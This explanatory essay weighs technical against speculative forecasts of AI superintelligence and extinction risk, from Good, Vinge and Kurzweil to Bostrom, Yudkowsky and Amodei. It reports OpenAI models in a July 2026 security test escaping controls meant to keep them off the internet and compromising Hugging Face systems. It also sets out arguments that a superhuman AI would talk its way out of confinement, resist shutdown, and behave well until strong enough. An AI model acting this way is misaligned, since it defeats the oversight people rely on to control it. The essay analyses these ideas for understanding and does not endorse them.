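# Speculative futurism and engineering practice in predictions about artificial intelligence

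## What makes a forecast about AI technical or speculative

Forecasts about artificial intelligence draw on two sources. Engineers measure what AI systems do and can partly explain how they do it, while philosophers, futurists and novelists imagined thinking machines long before anyone could build one. Most well-known forecasts use both sources. Critics complain that predictions of immortality, of machines far cleverer than any person, or of human extinction are no longer grounded in engineering. The forecasters reply that a useful forecast has to go beyond what engineers have already built.

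That argument reached a very large audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". In a post reprinted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed Coxon the same night. Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

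The exact wording matters because some retellings changed it. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's post with its date, 9 September 2026, so the decade ends in September 2036. Two pieces critical of the number, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) and *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026), put the deadline at 2030, perhaps by merging Hubinger's post with Coxon's "end of the decade". Spread evenly, a 10% chance by 2030 would mean more than double the yearly risk of a 10% chance by 2036, but Hubinger did not spread the risk evenly. The radio station Gaydio reported that Hubinger also described the risk from present models as low. The estimate concerns a superintelligence that does not exist yet but might arise once AI could build smarter versions of itself.

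Many of the replies in effect called the warning science fiction. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, complained of "sci-fi scenarios" that skip the technical details, since no one knows how to build a superintelligence. The philosopher Véliz wrote of "Terminator rehashed". A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. The cognitive scientist Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, was scathing about "end-of-the-world fantasies" but also made the more useful point that some of what Coxon said was true and some was speculative, and that the media rarely tell the two apart.

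A single forecast can combine technical and speculative claims, as a passage from Coxon's thread shows. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Coxon's prediction that AI models will soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Coxon adds that everyone has "witnessed the progress" in such fields and that "progress is not slowing". Together, these statements claim that AI agents have broken into real computer systems, are still improving, and will soon be able to break into any system. The break-ins are on record, the improvement is a trend, and "soon" extends that trend into the future. The claim about "any system" is conjecture, because a record of successful attacks, however rapid the improvement, does not show that every defence will fail. Readers who have followed news of the break-ins may accept the whole forecast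 because its first part is true, while readers who find its ending absurd may dismiss the break-ins too.

### Technical and speculative claims

A technical claim about what an AI system does or will do is based on a measurement, a demonstrated component, or a mechanism that people understand. For example, METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that about half the time it completed software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Others could check this estimate by repeating the test, though they might get a different answer.

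A speculative claim depends on at least one step that nobody has yet measured, demonstrated or explained. One example is the claim that "an AI system that can redesign itself will soon outthink all of humanity." AI models already help write the code and plan the experiments behind their successors, but no one has seen this process produce a system that outthinks humanity, and no one has a tested theory of how far it would go.

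Extrapolation falls between technical and speculative forecasting because it extends a measured trend beyond the data, on the assumption that the trend's causes will persist. For example, a forecaster might predict that time horizons will keep growing at their recent rate for another two years. The past growth has been measured, but future growth depends on a continued supply of money, computing power and research ideas, and forecasters understand some of those causes better than others. This forecast is fairly technical over two years but would be mostly speculative if extended to twenty.

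Whether a claim is technical or speculative depends on the support for it, not on whether it is true. A technical claim based on test scores can be false, because test questions have leaked into the training data of AI models and inflated their scores, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Speculation can also prove correct, and they note that science fiction writers explored cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before either existed.

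The strangeness of a forecast is also weak evidence that it is speculative. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he classes his earlier arguments as "layer-1", meaning the objections that occur to people first and that already have standard answers. Those answers may be wrong, and Gowers remains very unsure about the risk, but someone who rejects the extinction forecast has to address them, not just say that it sounds like a film.

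Several critics suspected a marketing motive, as Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Coxon, however, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his own shares would have vested. That is decent evidence of sincerity, and Marcus accepts him as a witness to what people inside the companies think. But a sincere insider may know little more than anyone else about whether AI could in fact kill everyone, particularly where the answer depends on war, biology or government.

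### What a number adds

Hubinger's 10% is what people in the field call a p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Gold (2026) makes the clearest case against such figures in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Epidemiologists facing COVID, for example, had earlier outbreaks to compare. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, so the 10% is a degree of belief that isn't based on a data set. Gold argues that the public takes it as an expert measurement.

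Gold is right about what kind of number this is, and other people's figures look no more like measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work underlying modern AI, has said both that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years and that the existential threat is "more than 50%"; *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes both remarks. Fortune (2026) noted that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Such a survey measures opinion accurately enough, but it does not measure the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside the companies, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

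Putting a number on a speculative claim doesn't make it technical, but it is still useful because it exposes disagreements that words can hide. "A serious risk" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, and those call for very different policies.

A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for what observation, by what date, would make it true or false. Hubinger's forecast has an event and a date, but nobody would be left to confirm it if humanity went extinct. If humanity is alive and well in 2036, that will count only slightly against someone who gave survival a chance of up to 90%. Such a forecaster can be checked only over many predictions, and extinction offers at most one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote instead of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction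 (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks what would be similarly bad and objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. Unless both points are resolved, two people could see the same events and disagree about whether Marks had been right.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions vary, and forecast dates vary widely with them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while one research group scores models against the abilities of a well-educated adult and gave GPT-5, released in 2025, 57%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, the corresponding median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues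 attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to differing definitions, though they find that people who share a definition and the same data still reach very different conclusions. Forecasting platforms have to pick targets they can check, which tend to be easier. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026.

Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. It means AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Some forecasters expect AGI to lead to superintelligence quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI that can improve AI does so faster and faster. The singularity is the supposed point after which such AI drives technical change too fast for anyone to foresee. Transhumanism is the view that people ought to use technology to exceed human limits, including ageing and death. Many transhumanists look to superintelligence for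 the means, which is why promises of immortality and warnings of extinction often come from the same circles.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Discussions of p(doom) switch between this broader meaning and extinction alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a different event from the one Hubinger described, although newspapers put the two figures side by side.

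### Capability, use and effect

People who argue about AI forecasts often fail to distinguish between what AI will be able to do, when people will use it widely, and how it will affect the world. Sarma and colleagues separate the three and point out that computer scientists mostly forecast abilities while economists mostly forecast effects. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no large impact on jobs before 2045 may both be correct.

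The gap between a technology's first use and its wider effects can be long. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so AI may not take as long. A capability can also cause harm directly, before it is widely used. Hall recounts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a security test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

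As of December 2026 those capabilities are considerable. Much of the recent progress has come through agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step towards a goal and carry it out. Newport notes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that millions of software developers use them every day. The best agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superintelligence, rate Anthropic's Mythos model as equal to a nation state at hacking. There is also evidence of hacking ability from Anthropic itself, which disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests.

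Language models make odd mistakes. They drafted most of the text of the RAND review in late 2025, and its human authors had to remove references to papers that did not exist. No one has yet built a superintelligence or shown a method that would keep one under control.

Researchers and critics hold four competing views about the future of AI. Bensinger and colleagues, and many researchers inside the AI companies, expect machines to far exceed human ability because they see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Newport and other computer scientists object that no one knows how to build such machines. Other critics, including Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, think the forecasts are persuasive because they are based on older stories, including religious and utopian ones, retold in technical language. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect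 AI to bring major changes, but slowly, because people and institutions need time to absorb it.

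## The case for expecting machines far beyond human ability

People expected machines to far exceed human ability before any machine could hold a conversation. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments; Muehlhauser, 2012). I. J. Good, the chief statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, turned that remark into an argument that forecasters still use.

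### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had the core of it by 1959. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he proposed putting a good enough machine to work "designing an even better machine", after which machines would take over all the problems of science. Good (1962) added a guess about cost. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he thought, they could probably build one with a baby's for many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for only a little more. The version that everyone quotes is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which has four steps:

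1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, until they had left human intelligence far behind.

AI models already help to build their successors, which is evidence for step 2. Step 3 follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Steps 1 and 4 are conjectures. Good thought it "more probable than not" that step 1 would come true in the twentieth century, but it didn't. He was closer on the kind of machine. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI models are artificial neural networks.

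The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, located the weak point in step 4 and called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The outcome depends heavily on this thesis. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designers. After 49 generations, the machines would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process, and Chalmers uses 100 times as an example of superintelligence. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting point. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so observers could not tell from one success at self-improvement which series had begun.

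No one has measured how the gains behave above the human level. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats this as an economic question about the growth that comes from reinvesting cognitive ability in producing more of it, and he calls it an open problem.

Chalmers nevertheless thinks, for good reasons, that the argument deserves to be taken seriously. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it much faster. Programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved once they work, so anyone who expects progress to stop at the human level has to explain why the limit would be there. The proportionality thesis needs to hold for only a few dozen steps. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It would work with a narrower skill such as programming, provided that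 better programmers can build still better programmers and that other abilities improve along with programming.

A related argument concerns speed alone. Suppose the researchers are AIs running on the computers they design, and each doubling of computer speed takes them two years of their own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, though Chalmers notes that human brains are probably far from the physical limits. The calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky gave a version of the argument that pointed to a singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete.

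Chalmers was much more cautious about dates. He used "before long" to mean within centuries, and in 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a war or a deliberate decision to stop.

Good's 1965 passage claims that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations of the passage, including the one in Chalmers, omit this condition, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces it. Good found it curious that people so seldom raised the question of control outside science fiction, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". The first full statement of the argument therefore acknowledged science fiction, although none of the argument's four steps depends on it.

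### Vinge and the end of foresight

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted when the explosion would happen: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI itself, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Having several routes makes a forecast more reliable, because if one fails the others remain open, but three of these four depend on better hardware and could fail together.

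Vinge's best-known addition is the claim that forecasting breaks down. People predict the future with models that assume humans are the cleverest actors, and he argued that they will have to discard those models once that stops being true. This is why he borrowed the word "singularity". The claim is plausible, but it undercuts every forecast of life after that point, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for that period, chiefly the rise of humans among the other animals.

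Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent or contain the event. A country that banned an advance in automation would merely let another country get it first, because the economic and military advantages are so large. To show why confining the machine would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds of the masters' time, and would sooner or later find some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He thought built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour unrestricted machines.

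Only the hardware trend rests on data. The points about competition and confinement are extrapolated from ordinary experience, which may not carry over. Vinge acknowledged that his forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most scientists believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up. He returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

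### Kurzweil's curves and dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the hardware trend into a forecasting method. He measures how much computing a dollar has bought over time, estimates how much computing a human brain does, and extends the trend until it reaches that estimate.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The doubling time shortened from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and one year by 2001. He explained this with a feedback loop, in which better computers help engineers to design the next ones and also attract more investment. When one technology runs out, as he expected the shrinking of flat chips to do by 2019, another takes over. It had already happened four times, from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated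 circuits. He fitted this curve to the data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil projected that computing power per dollar would follow a double exponential, so that the growth rate itself increases over time. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains together around 2049.

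Large errors in the brain estimate have little effect on the predicted date, which is one attraction of the method. If neurons are a thousand times more complex than he assumed, the date slips by about nine years, and if they are a million times more complex, it slips by only 17. This follows from the accelerating curve, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that the acceleration continues.

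In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing in text so well that judges could not tell it from a person, and that the singularity would follow in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the reasoning behind the second date. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, roughly the capacity of all living human brains. He expects the world to be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing by then, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. AI Impacts points out that the calculation gives no reason to set the threshold at a billion. On the same figures, new machines would match all human brains in the early 2030s, but Kurzweil judged that this would not yet be profound enough, so the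 2045 date depends partly on his judgment.

The case for 2029 has a different gap, which is software. Kurzweil agreed that enough hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the rest to come mainly from copying the design of the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. But the amount of scan data doesn't measure how well people understand the brain, and AI Impacts notes that he never put software and hardware on the same timescale. The Singularity Institute, which campaigned for research on the dangers of AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared his expectation of an intelligence explosion. But it suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster chips alone would not solve it.

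Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation, which matches his figure of a doubling every sixteen months. That is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, when he expected the pace to keep rising. He also says that many forecasters have moved towards his date for human-level AI because of large language models. Those models learned from enormous quantities of text, whereas he had mainly expected the software to come from brain scans.

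Kurzweil's forecasts have much less data behind them once they move beyond the price of computing. In 2001 he expected nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, to be practical by about 2030. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every connection, and a computer could then recreate the person. In the 2024 book, he predicts that nanotechnology will link the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and that medicine will defeat ageing on the way to the singularity. Kurzweil presented the nanobots as another extrapolation, arguing that only their "size and cost" were not yet practical and that both were falling across technology in general. But he had no working brain-scanning nanobot whose size and cost he could plot, so this forecast was speculative, however reliable the trend in chip prices may be.

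More computing power would make a better copy of a person's brain, but engineering cannot settle whether uploading would end death or whether the copy would be conscious. Kurzweil raised the first problem himself by imagining that someone scanned his brain while he slept, built a new Ray, and then told the old one that nobody needed him any more. The copy would share his memories and insist on being Ray, but the old Ray would conclude that "he's not me, because I'm still here". Kurzweil also accepted that no objective test can settle whether the copy is conscious.

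### Bostrom on goals and means

Good had said that the outcome would depend on the machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why the outcome might be bad even if nobody intended harm. His argument rests on two general claims about goals.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A machine could be superb at planning and still have a goal that people find pointless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence would not guarantee that its goals included human welfare.

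His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals call for the same means. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, prove theorems or do almost anything else is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, improves its abilities and acquires resources. It would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death. The Singularity Institute had made a similar point. It dismissed the "robot rebellion" of resentful machines as science fiction and considered indifference the more plausible danger, because AI systems might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive.

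Bostrom then argued that if one superintelligence got far enough ahead of everyone else, nobody could correct it, and its goals would determine the future. Good behaviour in earlier tests would offer little reassurance, because a machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to. So developers would have to get the goals right before the machine became that powerful.

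The orthogonality thesis is a philosophical claim about what is possible. It is hard to refute, but it leaves open how likely real training methods are to produce a dangerous goal. There is some early evidence for instrumental convergence. The OpenAI models that got around their controls during a security test in July 2026 treated a barrier as an obstacle to the task. Bostrom's argument predicts this kind of behaviour, although the incident doesn't show a lasting goal or a plan to gain power. There are no data on whether a superintelligence would get so far ahead that nobody could stop it.

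Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument for a general audience, and much more confidently, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers make a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want. They do not write its goals directly or design the system in detail, and they cannot fully read the result. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because training rewards behaviour, the model's goals may match the intended ones only in situations that came up in training. A superintelligence would pursue those goals in new situations, and very few possible goals are best served by keeping people alive. The first attempt would have to succeed, because a failure would leave no survivors to try again. Bostrom presented disaster as the default that careful work might avoid, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to doing that work, and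 they want governments to stop attempts to build a superintelligence.

It is well documented that developers do not fully understand the inside of their models and that training sometimes produces behaviour they did not want. No measurement supports the further claim that extinction is nearly certain, which is an inference about systems that do not exist. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the AIs of early 2025 as "shallow" and direct their concern at "what comes after". They also observed that those systems could not do substantial scientific research. AI systems have since done such research, at least in mathematics, which supports their expectation of rising ability but not their view of the goals such machines would have.

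### Hope and fear from the same premises

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky agree on most of the argument, though Kurzweil expects people to live far beyond their natural span and Yudkowsky expects them all to die. Both think that human-level AI is achievable, that machines would surpass that level, and that the result would overturn nearly everything else.

Conference organisers used to pair Kurzweil, as the optimist, with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned in *Wired* about self-replicating machines and wanted researchers to give up some lines of work. Kurzweil rejected that proposal, but he wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy "on the key issue of feasibility". When a Nobel laureate on one panel dismissed Joy's fears because such machines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a century's progress, at the current rate, would take only 25 years.

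The same author often considers both utopia and extinction possible. Good wrote in 1959 that the machines would bring either utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. By 1965 he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge discussed both immortality and extinction in the same paper. Kurzweil warns in his 2024 book that "our very survival is in question" if people fail to meet the challenges.

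The forecasters disagree about what the machines will want and who will control them. Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, making it "an extension of ourselves" and mostly removing the problem of a rival with foreign goals. This depends heavily on the brain connections he predicts, which are among his least supported claims, and on their arriving no later than superhuman AI. If the AI comes first, people would face the separate machine that Bostrom described for some years. Vinge doubted that merging was safe in any case, because it would give enormous power to humans, who evolved a taste for deadly competition.

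### Amodei on science-fiction language

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of the case for radical change but does not want to sound like its earlier advocates. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he advised writers to avoid "sci-fi" baggage, such as uploaded minds, space exploration and "general cyberpunk vibes". He said he was not judging whether such technologies are possible. He objected to the tone because it brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable and makes people take the claims less seriously. He also objected to company leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

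The essay also differs from the older forecasts in substance. Amodei imagined millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but he argued that even this would not transform the world within days. Cells take time to grow, and experiments often have to be run one after another. Some data do not exist yet, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits change slowly, and physics sets hard limits. He proposed that forecasters ask how much extra intelligence would help with each task. This improves on Good's fourth step, which assumes that only thinking takes time.

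Amodei's forecast is still very bold. He thought that the discovery of basic tools in biology could speed up tenfold or more. As evidence he cited the gene-editing method CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. That delay suggests that ideas were scarcer than equipment, but the factor of ten is a guess, as Amodei more or less admits by calling the whole exercise a set of educated guesses.

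In January 2026 he published a companion essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). In it he criticises "doomerism", his term for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He says some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction to demand extreme measures without enough evidence. He counts misaligned goals among the main risks, but rejects the argument that training must inevitably produce a machine that seeks power, which he says is a loose conceptual argument mistaken for a proof. Here he disagrees directly with Yudkowsky and Soares, more about evidence than tone. He still uses fiction himself, opening the essay with a scene from *Contact*, a film about a message from aliens.

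A forecast can use plainer language without being more technical. Amodei writes that behind the swings in public mood is a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, remarks that the trend is smooth only from a distance, and compares the claim to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, so that it still holds. Amodei also wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own next generation without human help. This prediction puts a date on Good's third step, with the two-year limit falling in January 2028.

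## The engineering objection that no one knows how to build what is forecast

Amodei's suggestion that AI could be building its own next generation by early 2028 is a prediction about engineering. Other people who build or study machines object that nobody can describe how a superintelligence would work or list the steps for making one. If they are right, nobody can say when it will arrive or what it will be able to do.

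Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a large AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has made this case at the greatest length. In an essay on the future of robotics and AI, Brooks (2017) described seven mistakes that he kept finding in other people's predictions. He thinks human-level AI is possible, and says he would never have gone into the field otherwise, but he thinks people are much further from knowing how to build it than most pundits suppose.

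### Short-run overestimates

The first mistake is one the futurist Roy Amara described: people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely, first used them for that in the 1991 Gulf War, and nearly cancelled the programme several times before it generally accepted GPS in the early 2000s. Today GPS helps synchronise the electricity grid, track people on parole and decide which variety of seed to plant in each part of a field. Brooks thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again in 2017.

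Amara's law doesn't specify how long the short run or the long run lasts, so it fits almost any history in hindsight and is little help in making predictions. Brooks concedes that the real question is how long the long run will be. One of his readers pointed out that exponential growth looks like a slow start followed by a surprise, which is a problem for Brooks's essay because it goes on to attack exponential forecasts.

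### Imagined technology treated as magic

The second mistake bears most directly on superintelligence. Brooks starts from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He imagines bringing Isaac Newton forward in time and handing him an iPhone. The phone shows Newton a film of the English countryside, plays church music and displays his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. It lights up the dark, takes pictures, does arithmetic and counts his steps.

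Newton could not explain any of this, so he could not tell what else the phone might do. He might never guess that he could use it to talk to someone on the other side of the world. He might well assume that it would work forever, as a prism does, because he would know nothing about electricity or batteries. He might also think that it could turn lead into gold, since it can make light without fire. Brooks uses the story to criticize people who expect too much of AI, but it shows that Newton might underestimate the phone as well as overestimate it.

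Brooks argues that once people imagine a technology so advanced that they know none of its limits, their claims about it are no longer falsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show them to be wrong. He regularly runs into this in debates about whether to fear AGI, when opponents tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be. Brooks answers that this "is not an argument". Nobody knows how to build AGI, so nobody knows its properties, and debaters quickly begin to treat those unknown properties as unlimited.

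Vinge's argument that nobody could confine a superhuman machine is open to this objection. Suppose an engineer proposes to cut the machine's internet connection. A believer can answer that the machine will persuade a guard to restore it. If the engineer removes the guards, the believer can say that the machine will find a hardware flaw no human has thought of. Each answer appeals to an ability that nobody has specified, so no safeguard could count against the claim. The claim may still be true, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between a good safeguard and a bad one.

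Forecasters can avoid the problem by saying what the machine could not do and by naming the means it would use. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) to a sceptical talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, does some of both. It concedes that all the computing power in the universe could not crack a 2048-bit RSA encryption key by trying every possibility. It also lists ways a machine without a body could act in the world, all of them things that anyone can do online, such as trading shares, hiring freelancers, and renting computers to run more copies of a program. People can test whether an AI system can do those things. Brooks's objection has little force against such claims, or against Amodei's list of the bottlenecks that would slow down even a country of geniuses.

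*Superintelligence* (2016), a talk Cegłowski published on his site Idle Words, opens with a question someone asked in 1945 about whether the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere. The worry was reasonable, because two nitrogen nuclei forced together hard enough become magnesium and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 million electronvolts. Physicists at Los Alamos understood the laws of nuclear reactions well enough to calculate whether the reaction could sustain itself, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Nobody has equations like that for intelligence, so nobody can calculate either that a superintelligence would kill everyone or that there is a margin of safety.

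Brooks thinks that because no one knows how to build superintelligent machines, the burden of proof is on the people warning about them. When a reader complained that similar arguments could dismiss global warming, he replied that there had long been data on global warming, but "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. He added that people can imagine any number of horrible futures, and if they take them all seriously they will be too frightened to do anything.

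"No evidence at all" goes too far, though the point is fair about horrible futures in general. Brooks writes in the same essay that human-level AI is of course possible in principle. Cegłowski, who is at least as hostile to the forecasts, grants that brains are ordinary matter and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He compares the human mind to a cheetah, which must have looked like the fastest thing possible until people built motorcycles. These points are some evidence that machines could exceed human ability, but not of when that would happen or that their power would be unlimited.

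### Performance, competence and suitcase words

The third mistake Brooks describes is judging a machine's abilities from a small sample, as people judge one another's. This usually works with people. A stranger who gives clear directions in the street can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. In 2017 an image-labelling program could correctly describe a photograph as showing people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who gave that description would also know roughly how far people can throw a Frisbee and whether a three-month-old baby could play. The program could only label photographs and couldn't answer either question.

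The example is out of date, since anyone can now show a photograph to a chatbot and get sensible answers to those questions. But the mistake is still easy to make, because language models have different strengths and weaknesses from people. The models that drafted the RAND review invented papers to cite, which a person able to draft a review of a research field would not normally do. In his May 2025 essay *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks blamed the excitement about generative AI on this mistake and on belief in magic.

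The fourth mistake comes from what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which have many meanings packed into them. Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, but "learn" covers both. People who hear that a machine has learned something picture a person absorbing a new subject, but in 2017 researchers had to prepare special data and a custom learning structure for each new problem. Similarly, the programs that beat champions at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 "played" without any notion of what a game is, and a small change in the rules would have defeated them. Brooks lists 22 verbs that mislead people in this way, including "reason", "understand" and "hallucinate".

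Language models have since weakened the point about learning, because a single model can write code, translate and summarise a contract without anyone rebuilding it for each job. The point about words still applies to "intelligence". Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, proficiency with language or an ability to predict the future. MIRI replies that the debate hardly changes if people drop the phrase and talk about particular abilities. Chalmers did this with programming, but he then had to state the assumption, implicit in the word "intelligence", that a machine's other abilities would rise too.

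### Exponentials, films and factories

The fifth mistake Brooks describes is "exponentialism". When Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, he had four data points and extended them by ten years. The trend lasted five decades, although the doubling time grew to more than two years. Brooks says it lasted because a chip only has to register whether there is a charge in a given place, so engineers could keep halving the number of electrons until so few remained that quantum effects took over.

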